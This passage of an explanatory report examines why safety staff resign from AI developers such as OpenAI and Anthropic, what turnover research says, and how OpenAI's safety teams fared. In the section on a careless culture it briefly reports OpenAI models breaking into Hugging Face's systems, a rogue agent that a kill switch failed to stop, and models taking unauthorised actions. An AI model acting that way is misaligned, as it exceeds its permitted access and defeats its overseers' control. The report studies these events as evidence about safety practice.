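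The clubs provide a larger sample but a less direct test, because the researchers did not measure job-hunting there. People at the clubs were less likely to quit when their colleagues were more embedded. The researchers calculated that one standard deviation more embeddedness among colleagues cut a person's annual chance of quitting from 15.4% to 8.5%. That drop looks too big for their regression coefficient of −0.19. On the usual reading, this coefficient multiplies the odds of quitting by e^−0.19, or 0.83, which would lower 15.4% only to about 13%. The same check on the bank's job-hunting result gives a fall of 37%, close to the published 35%.

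The results from the two companies don't prove that quitting is contagious. A bad branch manager could make everyone look for work at once and then quit around the same time, without influencing each other. Felps and colleagues controlled for local unemployment, satisfaction and commitment, but not for leadership quality or pay policy. They also had no record of what people saw or heard their colleagues do.

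Older research on friendships at work suggests that a resignation might make some colleagues more loyal and unsettle others. Krackhardt and Porter found in 1985 that people whose close contacts had quit tended to think better of their jobs, presumably because they had to justify staying. A year later they found that people in similar positions in a company's communication network often quit in clusters.

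People may also leave together because one of them is recruiting the others. When Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, she hired about 20 people from OpenAI. From outside, that can look just like contagion, although her former colleagues may have been happy at OpenAI before she recruited them.

### What carries over to AI developers

Like AI researchers, the nurses in Morrell's study could easily find other work. Of the 352, 339 had an offer or thought one highly likely. Under the rules for sorting leavers, only people with no likely offer can be classed as planned exits, walk-outs or slow exits, so only three nurses ended up in those groups. The same rules would misclassify many AI departures. A researcher who resigns in disgust, knowing that three companies would hire her, could not count as a walk-out even if those companies played no part in her decision. As Morrell and colleagues suggest,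 researchers studying turnover need to ask whether an offer played any part in the decision, not just whether one existed.

Easy access to other jobs should also make attitudes matter more to whether people quit. A disillusioned employee in a weak job market may have to wait years for another job, while an AI researcher may need only a few weeks. Unvested shares make attitudes matter less, especially for people who joined when the shares were cheap. These two effects may roughly cancel out for some employees and not at all for others, so there is little reason to expect the correlations from the clubs or the bank to hold at an AI developer.

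Moral reasons for quitting are harder to fit into this research. Satisfaction surveys capture them poorly, because a safety researcher can like her work, pay and colleagues and still think the company is doing something wrong. The idea of a shock that clashes with a person's values explains such departures well, and Hitzig's resignation over advertising in ChatGPT looks like an example. Moral concern can also keep people in their jobs, because someone who believes a company is building something dangerous may think it more important to stay and make it safer.

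Lee and Mitchell's model best explains clusters of resignations after a company decision. If a developer abandons a safety promise, everyone who cared about the promise gets the same shock on the same day. Mobley's model has no such trigger, so it could explain a cluster only if many people happened to finish deliberating at the same time. After the initial resignations, contagion could lead to more, as people who were not much troubled by the decision see their colleagues leave.

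Shared shocks, contagion and money should each produce a different pattern of departures. If a company decision is the shared shock, people should leave soon after it, from several teams at once, and most of them should be people who objected to it. If contagion is the cause, departures should come later and spread through teams or groups of friends. If money is the main reason, departures should follow vesting dates and tender offers, regardless of what the company has just decided. The patterns can overlap, since someone who decides to leave in March may wait until June for her shares.

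Some clusters of departures happen by chance. In a team of 20 with 15% annual turnover, the probability that three or more people leave in a given month is only about 0.2%. But a company with 100 such teams should see this happen two or three times a year, and reporters are more likely to notice those teams than the rest.

The four senior exits in one week of February 2026 came from three companies, so one company's decision can't easily explain them all. Such a decision could more plausibly explain the departures from OpenAI's AGI-safety staff, where at least nine people probably left one small group within months. But a shock, a gradual loss of trust or the example of colleagues could each have led to a similar number of departures. To distinguish between these causes, a researcher would need to know when each person decided to leave, which teams they belonged to and when their shares vested.

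## What reasons have AI staff given for leaving over safety?

AI staff who left over safety have mostly complained about too few resources for safety work, leaders they no longer trusted, limits on what they could publish, a particular product or contract, the race between companies, or a careless culture. Most of these accounts look sincere. Some of them gave up or risked money by leaving, and colleagues or later events have confirmed parts of what several of them said. But people often leave for more than one reason, and only a small minority explain themselves in public.

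### Resources and priorities

Leike's superalignment team at OpenAI was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders (Fortune, 2025).

Alignment researchers need a lot of computing power because they run experiments on large models. Product teams want the same chips, so a safety team can run short without anyone deciding to cut its research. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but according to later press reports, the team never got it. That reported shortfall is stronger evidence of neglect than Leike's impression, because people who run research teams nearly always want more resources than they have.

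Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

### Lost trust in leadership

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to manage superintelligent systems, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. No such systems existed, so he was predicting how the leaders would behave in a situation they had not yet faced. A company can't easily rebut such a prediction, even with a good safety record, which OpenAI claimed to have.

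William Saunders, who managed superalignment work at OpenAI, also resigned in 2024. He said the company's culture made thorough safety testing difficult, and he compared OpenAI to the Titanic. In an interview quoted by NDTV, he said that nobody fundamentally knows how AI works inside, and that many people at OpenAI thought something dangerous could be three years away. If either claim were right, hurried testing would be a serious failing, because testers would have little time to find problems they could not predict from theory.

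### Freedom to publish and speak

Some people leave so that they can speak more freely. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024 and said he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on his team, left about a month later, after OpenAI had dissolved the team. She said she could do more for safe AGI from outside.

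Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. A developer can reasonably keep its training methods from competitors, but competition is a poor excuse for holding back, for example, a study of how AI affects jobs.

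Limits on publishing matter for safety because outsiders depend on published research to learn about risks. Researchers also build their reputations on what they publish, so someone who leaves over these limits may be acting out of both public spirit and self-interest.

Leaving can also make it easier to criticise the whole industry. CNN reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google not long after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and then began to warn about threats to human existence.

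### Objections to a product or contract

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI after two years and explained why in a New York Times essay in February 2026. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they think it has no ulterior motive. She feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She did not claim to have seen such manipulation, but she thought OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people using the product.

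The advertisements were only part of her reason for leaving. She wrote that the week's events had "confirmed my slow realization" that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Researchers who study turnover would describe this as a shock at the end of a slow decline. Someone who resigns over a specific decision may have had doubts long before it.

A week earlier, Altman had responded to a Super Bowl commercial in which Anthropic criticised the advertisements. He argued that they would pay for free access to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. In 2024 he had called advertising a "last resort". Free access is a benefit, but it doesn't address Hitzig's worry about how advertisers could use what people confide in ChatGPT.

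Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Gizmodo quotes her as saying that she had "deep respect for Sam and the team". Sam Altman acknowledged that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He was conceding that OpenAI had handled the deal badly, not that it should have refused it.

Outsiders can check a reason based on a specific company decision more easily than a general loss of trust, because they can see that OpenAI introduced advertisements and signed a contract. They can't tell whether Hitzig or Kalinowski would have stayed if it had done neither.

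### The race between companies

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". As Nolan explains, Anthropic's theory is that no competitor will be as responsible, so the world is safer if Anthropic builds the most powerful systems first.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview, adds that he no longer believes any company can develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Anthropic could have done little on its own to keep him, because no company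 can end the AI race by itself. OpenAI, by contrast, could have given Leike more computing power or Brundage more freedom to publish.

Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press. Its reporter Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon objected that competition makes promises like this hard to keep.

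Two of Coxon's former colleagues replied. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for the company, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought that developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men had little to gain by backing a critic of their employer, so their posts are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately, although those fears could be mistaken.

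The same posts show that Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's fear of the race but stayed, so that fear can't fully explain why he left. More than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, and most of them have presumably stayed too. Coxon may have differed in his view of whether he could do any good from inside. His complaint about the race was also familiar by then. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a risky gamble in January 2025.

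Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because he was no longer sure that it made the world better, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which relays a Business Insider report. About three months later, he published an open letter to his former colleagues. He blamed the AI race partly on Anthropic's attitude, arguing that the company keeps advancing the most capable AI largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and that this gives its staff a standing reason to think badly of competitors, especially OpenAI.

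Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the leading developer's safety techniques spread to the others. Zarkesh replied that a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated the people it hopes to influence, and urged Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking. Similarly, Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this paranoia helped people justify pressing ahead.

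Zarkesh also praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and its habit of hiring altruistic people, so he doesn't seem to hold a grudge. But he said that talking to hundreds of people in AI and the media since leaving had made him surer of his decision, so his letter mixes his reasons for leaving with what he came to believe afterwards. The day after he published it, Amodei announced several measures to slow work on Anthropic's next generation of models for safety reasons, though apparently not in response to him.

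### A careless culture

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wants protections closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Iterative deployment works well when early failures are small enough to learn from and correct. Robinson argued that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, yet AI developers work with much less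 rigour and fewer backup protections than nuclear engineers.

He pointed to recent failures as evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and more recently a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him blaming "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted researchers to find ways to ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

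OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Nolan reported that OpenAI had paused some training that summer, but only after its models had taken unauthorised actions. That pause is consistent with both the company's reply and Robinson's description of people who repair things after they break. OpenAI could answer him better by citing cases in which it delayed a model before anything went wrong.

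Saunders had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's culture two years earlier, which suggests that the problem was not confined to one team or one summer. But the two accounts may not be independent. Robinson wrote that he agreed with others who had recently left, and he admitted that resigning from OpenAI in this way had become "something of a cliché".

### A letter without a specific reason

Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 is much harder to classify. He published it in full on his blog, under the name mrinank, in a post titled *Why I Left Anthropic*. He thanked his colleagues, said he had achieved what he wanted, and warned that "the world is in peril" from many connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that he had seen in himself, in society and at Anthropic how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that Anthropic staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what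 matters most".

He gave no example of those pressures, but he may have had specific ones in mind. In a footnote, he mentioned two internal documents in which he had discussed the problem in more detail, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He said he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented it.

Some news reports gave reasons that went beyond what Sharma wrote in his letter. NDTV wrote that he had highlighted "major internal friction", a strong reading of a sentence about pressure in a warm letter. Global News listed the industry's "sycophancy", the tendency of models to flatter users, among the crises that made him leave, but Sharma mentioned sycophancy only as a subject he had been glad to work on.

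Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, but PC Gamer called him the company's safety lead, and other outlets used similar titles. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The difference matters because a head of safety would know about far more of the company's decisions than the leader of one research team. Anthropic's correction doesn't contradict anything Sharma wrote, since he didn't claim to hold the larger job.

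### Other possible explanations

Many people leave AI developers for reasons unrelated to safety, and those reasons can also affect people who care about it. In interviews about departures from Google DeepMind, staff named pay, morale and the company's focus on products. One researcher who complains about product focus may think, as Leike did, that products are crowding out safety work, while another may simply miss doing basic science.

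A competitor's offer can explain when people leave and where they go. Leike joined Anthropic in the same month he left OpenAI, so he may have arranged the new job before he resigned. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Leike went there to continue his alignment research. He would probably have made the same move if his stated reason for leaving was true. VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro, another safety researcher, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. He may have thought he could do more good there, or liked the job better.

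Two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, left around the same time as Sharma to "start something new". People who leave to start a company can also be leaving over safety, as Anthropic's founders were in 2021. That decision has made them extremely rich, since Anthropic may soon be worth nearly $2 trillion on the stock market. But nobody in 2021 could have counted on such success, so it would be unfair to infer that they left for the money.

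Burnout is hard to separate from a complaint about pace. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) presents Robinson as no longer able to stand OpenAI's constant rush to release models, while Robinson stressed that the rush prevented people from taking enough care. Both could be true, because a rush that exhausts a safety team also leaves it less time to test. Sharma wrote that he wanted a period of silence "to rest, reflect, and integrate", which could reflect tiredness or a wish to write poetry.

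Reorganisations also push people out. Two of xAI's co-founders left in February 2026, and at least five other employees announced their departures within about a week. Musk said he had reorganised the company to speed up its growth and that this had "required parting ways with some people". CNN could not establish why the co-founders had gone. xAI was facing an international backlash at the time because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of women and children, but the departures should not count as safety resignations without better evidence.

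### How far to trust a stated reason

Like Coxon, Kokotajlo was willing to lose money over his objections. He risked his vested shares by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI.

Giving up a large shareholding to leave can be evidence that a researcher is sincere about leaving over safety. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 researchers say they left over safety and 50 of them mean it. If 20 of the sincere researchers gave up a large shareholding to leave, but only four of the others did, then 20 of the 24 who gave one up are sincere. Learning that a researcher gave up the shares would therefore raise the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 83%.

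Lost shares are weaker evidence if the person leaving is already rich, or if a new employer replaces the shares, as competitors often do for people they want to hire. Outsiders can't judge how much Coxon's sacrifice hurt him without knowing what his OpenAI shares are worth.

Some readers of Robinson's essay suspected that he could act on his conscience because he had enough money. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on moral grounds to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. PC Gamer joked that Sharma's shares might have only recently vested. Sharma had probably received some shares after two years at Anthropic, but so had most colleagues who joined when he did, and not all of them resigned.

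Disclosure would help readers judge what a departure cost the employee, but it would be little help in judging whether the criticism is correct. A rich employee may speak up because she no longer needs the salary and still describe the company accurately.

People leaving any job may also give a safe answer when their employer asks why in an exit interview, because they may need a reference or hope to come back. A confidential survey some months later should draw franker answers, although memories fade and people may revise their reasons, as Zarkesh perhaps did. The questions matter too, since the questionnaire that Morrell and colleagues gave to nurses often missed their private reasons.

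Public letters distort reasons differently, because people who want attention have an incentive to be dramatic. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views, and a calmer one would probably have drawn far fewer. Confidentiality agreements have the opposite effect, because they remove the details needed to check a complaint. Cunningham's reported message deserves some extra weight because he wrote it for colleagues, who knew the company well and could have spotted an exaggeration.

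The best-supported accounts are those that other people can confirm. Reports about computing power support Leike's account. Hubinger and Marks support part of what Coxon said, and the break-in at Hugging Face lends some support to Robinson's account. Kokotajlo's loss of trust can't be confirmed in this way, though the risk he took with his shares makes it hard to doubt that he felt it.

None of this shows why most departing staff leave, because most give no public reason. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 150 people left Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Less than 3% of them (Sharma, Coxon, Zarkesh and Benton) have published their reasons or their fears. If one in ten of the others left because of similar worries, about 15 people resigned over safety without saying so publicly.

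## How does losing staff affect performance and safety in other workplaces?

Workplaces that lose more staff perform slightly worse on average, and the harm is greater when the people who leave are experienced and work closely with others. Serious accidents are too rare to measure in most studies, so the best evidence is about quality and output in places such as hospital wards and research laboratories.

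### How departures do harm

Some of what an experienced employee knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Rubenstein and colleagues list the loss of tacit knowledge among the less visible harms of turnover, along with the loss of social capital, the value of people's working relationships. For example, a tester might know that one test gives false alarms after every software update. If she leaves, her successor could read the manual and still spend a week investigating one of them.

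Departures also break up teams that have learned to work together. A team of eight contains 28 pairs of colleagues. If a newcomer replaces one person, seven of those pairs have to learn to work together from scratch. If newcomers replace three people at once, 18 pairs do. Three resignations in one month can therefore disrupt a team much more than three spread over three years.

When people leave, their colleagues have to cover the missing work, interview candidates and train replacements. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) suggests that this extra load can make those colleagues look for other jobs too. In the studies it pooled, turnover correlated at 0.35 with other staff changes, such as transfers and dismissals. That is consistent with resignations leading to more resignations, but doesn't prove that they do.

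A team may also lose the people most willing to object. Suppose five people review a product that has a hidden flaw. Two are outspoken, and each has a 60% chance of noticing the flaw and saying so. The other three each have a 10% chance. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is 88%. It falls to 27% if the two outspoken reviewers resign, but only to 86% if two of the others do.

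### When a departure helps

Some departures are good for the employer. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987) pooled 24 studies covering 7,717 people and found a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving, so weaker performers were more likely to leave. If performance follows a bell curve, this correlation means that a company with 15% annual turnover loses about 23% of the weaker half of its staff each year and 7% of the stronger half.

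The pattern may be weaker at AI developers, or reversed, because their rivals try to hire the best people. The pattern also depends on what managers count as good performance. A safety tester who does her job well might get a poor rating because she keeps finding reasons to delay a launch.

Workplaces that lose a lot of staff don't seem to innovate more, even though newcomers can bring ideas and question old habits. Hancock and colleagues mention more innovation and lower wage costs as possible benefits of turnover, but in their results turnover had a stronger negative link with innovation than with any other kind of performance they examined.

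### What the meta-analyses found

Three teams published meta-analyses of turnover and organisational performance in 2013. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* found an average correlation of −0.03 across 48 samples, which is close to zero. Park and Shaw found −0.15. The results differed partly because the teams had pooled different research. Hancock and colleagues found only 29 studies that all three teams had used, and more than 90 papers that only one team had used. Their own larger analysis of 788 correlations from 121 studies gave an average of −0.04.

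This average combines very different kinds of performance, so the table gives some of the separate results from Hancock and colleagues. The last two columns convert each correlation into the share of workplaces that would perform better than the median, assuming turnover and performance both follow bell curves.

| Kind of performance | Correlation with turnover | Better than median, high-turnover half | Better than median, low-turnover half |
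|---|---|---|---|
| Financial performance | −0.03 | 49% | 51% |
| Efficiency | −0.11 | 46% | 54% |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.15 | 45% | 55% |
| Service quality | −0.22 | 43% | 57% |
| Innovation | −0.23 | 43% | 57% |

Turnover has a weaker link with profits than with the quality of the work, which makes sense because profits also depend on prices, competitors and luck. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* found a stronger link between turnover and performance in manufacturing, and when researchers measured quality and safety. Park and Shaw found that resignations and layoffs went with worse performance, while dismissals made almost no difference, perhaps because employers mostly dismiss people whose work is poor.

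Some researchers think there is an ideal turnover rate, high enough to remove poor performers and low enough to preserve knowledge. Hancock and colleagues tested this with data from 35 studies and concluded that performance may follow an inverted U, peaking at moderate turnover. But they report a positive coefficient for the square of turnover, and an inverted U needs a negative one. A positive coefficient would mean that each further departure does less harm than the one before. The coefficient is also too small, at 0.004, to guide any employer.

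These correlations can't show that departures cause bad results, because people also leave companies that are already failing. Hancock and colleagues found no statistically clear link between a company's earlier performance and its turnover, which is weak evidence against that explanation. But a bad manager could still cause both the departures and the bad results.

### Nurses and their patients

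Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, came closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied 907,993 patients on 151 wards in 76 American veterans' hospitals from October 2002 to September 2006. They compared each patient's length of stay with that expected for the diagnosis. An unexpectedly long stay can mean that nurses missed a treatment or were slow to notice a problem.

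They then compared each ward with itself from month to month within the same year. A ward with a good manager or modern equipment tends to have shorter stays, but those advantages rarely change from one month to the next, so they can't explain why patients stayed longer in the month a nurse left.

When a nurse with at least a year's experience on the ward left and nobody joined, patients stayed in hospital about 0.75% longer that month. The average stay was 5.9 days, so this added about an hour per patient, or nearly seven days of care a month on a typical ward with about 150 admissions. The estimate is only just distinguishable from chance. It counts nurses who were away for the whole month and later returned as departures, along with those who left for good.

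When Bartel and colleagues also counted departures by nurses with less than a year on the ward, the estimate fell by 70% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. New nurses probably take less knowledge with them when they leave, and their colleagues have had less time to come to rely on them.

A new nurse's arrival disrupted a ward about as much as an experienced nurse's departure, even when nobody had left. The newcomer has to learn how the ward works, and somebody has to teach her. This disruption was brief, with no measurable effect in the following month.

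Losing experience has a longer-lasting effect. Each year taken off the nurses' average time on the ward lengthened patients' stays by about 1.2%. On a ward with 20 nurses who work equal hours, replacing a nurse who has ten years' experience there with a novice lowers the average by half a year, which adds about 0.6% to each stay. That effect shrinks only as the ward's nurses build up experience again.

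Most of the useful experience seems to have been specific to the ward. Years spent elsewhere in the same hospital, or elsewhere in nursing, had no measurable effect on length of stay once the researchers accounted for time on the ward. Overtime by the ward's own nurses shortened stays, but temporary agency nurses didn't. An earlier study found that agency nurses had similar education and experience to regular staff, so the difference is probably that they didn't know the ward or the people on it.

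Bartel and colleagues found that nurses were no more likely to quit or change wards after a month of unusually long patient stays, which suggests that bad months were not driving nurses away. Transfers between similar wards were also very rare, so the results are unlikely to reflect managers moving good nurses to struggling wards.

Their results on direct harm to patients are much weaker. They found no significant link between nurse staffing and complications such as infections, which are rare on ordinary wards. At the study's complication rate of 1.4%, a ward with 150 admissions a month would have about two cases. If staff losses raised that rate by a tenth, the ward would see only one extra case every five months, so a single workplace can easily miss a real increase in danger.

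Other research that Bartel and colleagues cite did find serious harm. Patients admitted during nurses' strikes, when hospitals often bring in agency staff, were more likely to die in hospital. In other industries, employers that used contract workers tended to have more accidents. British hospitals provided worse care in areas where nurses could earn more in other jobs, because they struggled to attract and keep skilled staff. An AI developer whose rivals offer much higher pay could have a similar problem.

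Fast hiring could also disrupt AI developers, because it can leave a company with few people who know how things work even if nearly everyone stays. On the veterans' wards, nurses who had been there for less than a year worked 28% of the registered nurses' hours. Earlier estimates put growth in Anthropic's research and engineering staff at 152% a year and annual losses at about 7% of opening headcount. If both are right, about 63% of those staff have been there for less than a year.

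### Scientists and inventors who died

People usually choose when to leave a job, so their departures may coincide with other changes that affect their colleagues. Sudden deaths largely avoid this problem. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate showed a lasting fall of 5% to 8% on average.

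The researchers began with 248 scientists who died at 67 or younger, and excluded 136 whose deaths their colleagues could have expected. They matched the collaborators of the remaining 112 with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive, then compared how the two groups' output changed. For example, if both groups published four papers a year before the death, and afterwards the bereaved group published 4.2 and the other group 4.5, the estimated loss would be 0.3 papers a year, or about 7%.

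Each of the 112 scientists had worked with 47 co-authors on average. If those co-authors were equally productive, the combined drop in their publishing equaled the total output of two to four of them.

Azoulay and colleagues also found that output fell more among collaborators who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist. People who had collaborated closely or recently did slightly worse than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the main problem had been losing help with unfinished projects, the recent collaborators should have done much worse. Collaborators of scientists with strong links to research funders lost no more output than the rest, so losing a well-connected colleague didn't seem to matter much either. Output probably fell mainly because the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

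Inventors seem to depend more on the team itself. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors whose co-inventors had died early. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about 4% less than comparable inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was about 15% lower. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams, whose members had developed ways of working together that they could not easily rebuild with someone else.

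Both studies measure the effect of losing someone completely and without warning. A researcher who resigns can explain her unfinished work before she leaves, and other people can still read what she publishes later. If she joins a competitor, her old colleagues may lose access to her new ideas, but the field keeps them. A resignation can also do harm that a death does not, because she may recruit former colleagues or make them doubt the company.

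### The Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked at NASA's staffing and management as well as the foam. NASA and its contractors had cut the shuttle workforce heavily in the 1990s, and outside reviewers had warned that the programme was losing skills it needed.

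The inquiry includes an example of a poor handover. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage to the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Boeing, a contractor, had recently moved this work from California to Texas. The Board found that the engineer who ran the model in Texas had little experience with it and did not consult the more experienced engineers in California. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage.

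A more experienced analyst might not have saved the crew, because the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles. But someone who knew Crater well might have stressed that the piece of foam was far larger than anything the model had been tested on, so its answer deserved little trust either way.

Worried engineers also knew enough to ask for photographs of the wing from orbit, but managers did not pursue the request, and the engineers had too little authority to get the photographs taken.

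The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the loss of the shuttle as the foam that struck its wing. It listed years of limited resources and schedule pressure among the organisational causes, but it did not blame staff losses alone. It recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to control safety requirements, so that the managers responsible for the launch schedule could no longer waive them.

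We can't work out how often losing staff leads to disaster from the Columbia accident alone. Inquiries follow accidents, so organisations that lost just as many experienced people but had no accident receive much less attention.

### What follows for a safety team

The damage to a safety team depends heavily on who leaves. If only one person knows why a dangerous-capability test works, losing her could harm the team more than losing three people whose work others understand. A company could replace her within a month and report a safety team of the same size, even though nobody on it could interpret an odd test result.

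The number of people who leave at once also matters. If two of ten experienced testers resign, the other eight can train their successors, but if eight resign, the remaining two have to train eight newcomers while trying to keep up with the testing. Harm could therefore grow faster than the number of people who leave, although the hospital study did not test departures on that scale.

A good handover can reduce the loss. A departing employee could run a test alongside her successor, explain the results that puzzled her and record which warnings managers ignored. The best time to do this is before her last day, because a confidentiality agreement or a job with a competitor may prevent her from helping later.

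A new head of testing also needs the authority her predecessor had. If her predecessor could delay a launch and she can only send a memo, the company has weakened its safeguards, even if she is a better scientist. A year without an accident would be weak evidence that the safeguards still work, because a team that prevents rare accidents can become much worse at its job long before one happens.

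## What happened to safety work at AI developers after people left?

OpenAI has closed at least three teams with a safety role since May 2024 and reorganised others, usually by moving their work to other parts of the company. Some of that work clearly continued, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after internal tests. It is hard to tell how much was lost, because outsiders can't see how much money, computing power and time OpenAI gives to safety.

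| OpenAI team | Task | Size or promised resources | Who left | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (July 2023 to May 2024) | Learn to control AI much smarter than people | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike | Wider research groups took over the work |
| AGI Readiness (closed October 2024) | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Unknown | Brundage, then Campbell | Other teams absorbed it |
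| Mission Alignment (September 2024 to February 2026) | Promote OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Six or seven people | Nobody at first; Achiam in July 2026 | Staff moved to other teams |
| Safety systems (reorganised July 2026) | Make models safer and test them for dangerous abilities | Unknown | Johannes Heidecke, its head | An interim head, under a new vice-president of research and safety |
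| Preparedness (reportedly split up in July 2026) | Assess catastrophic risks from models | Unknown | Nobody; its head changed jobs within OpenAI | Senior staff for each subject; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to reach its goal and promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". People often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much larger promise.

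If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge would cover 2,000 of them. If the company's total then doubled every year, those 2,000 chips would make up 10% of the total by July 2024 and 1.25% by July 2027. OpenAI could keep its promise and still use nearly all its computing power for other things.

The team had no exclusive claim to the computing power either. OpenAI called the team its main bet on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute. In 2024, US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed the computing power to "AI safety", which could include work on today's chatbots as well as on future superintelligence.

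Even so, the team seems to have received far less than it expected. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never got the resources it was promised. Quartz, relaying the same report, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with the team, but Leike had already written under his own name that it was "struggling for compute".

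The lowest estimate is that the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. This figure is second-hand, from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which attributes it to a New Yorker investigation. If it is right, the company's growth can't easily explain the shortfall, because a fixed block of chips would fall from 20% of the total to 2% only if the total grew tenfold, and the team lasted just ten months.

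Strictly speaking, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the pledge. In the example above, where it owed 2,000 chips for four years, it could have provided none in the first year and about 2,700 in each of the other three. But a team with a four-year deadline would have lost a quarter of its time. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it has given to alignment research each year.

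Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team within days. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into broader research efforts. Individual projects could survive that change, but OpenAI no longer had a single group with a public goal and a deadline, so outsiders lost an easy way to check progress.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

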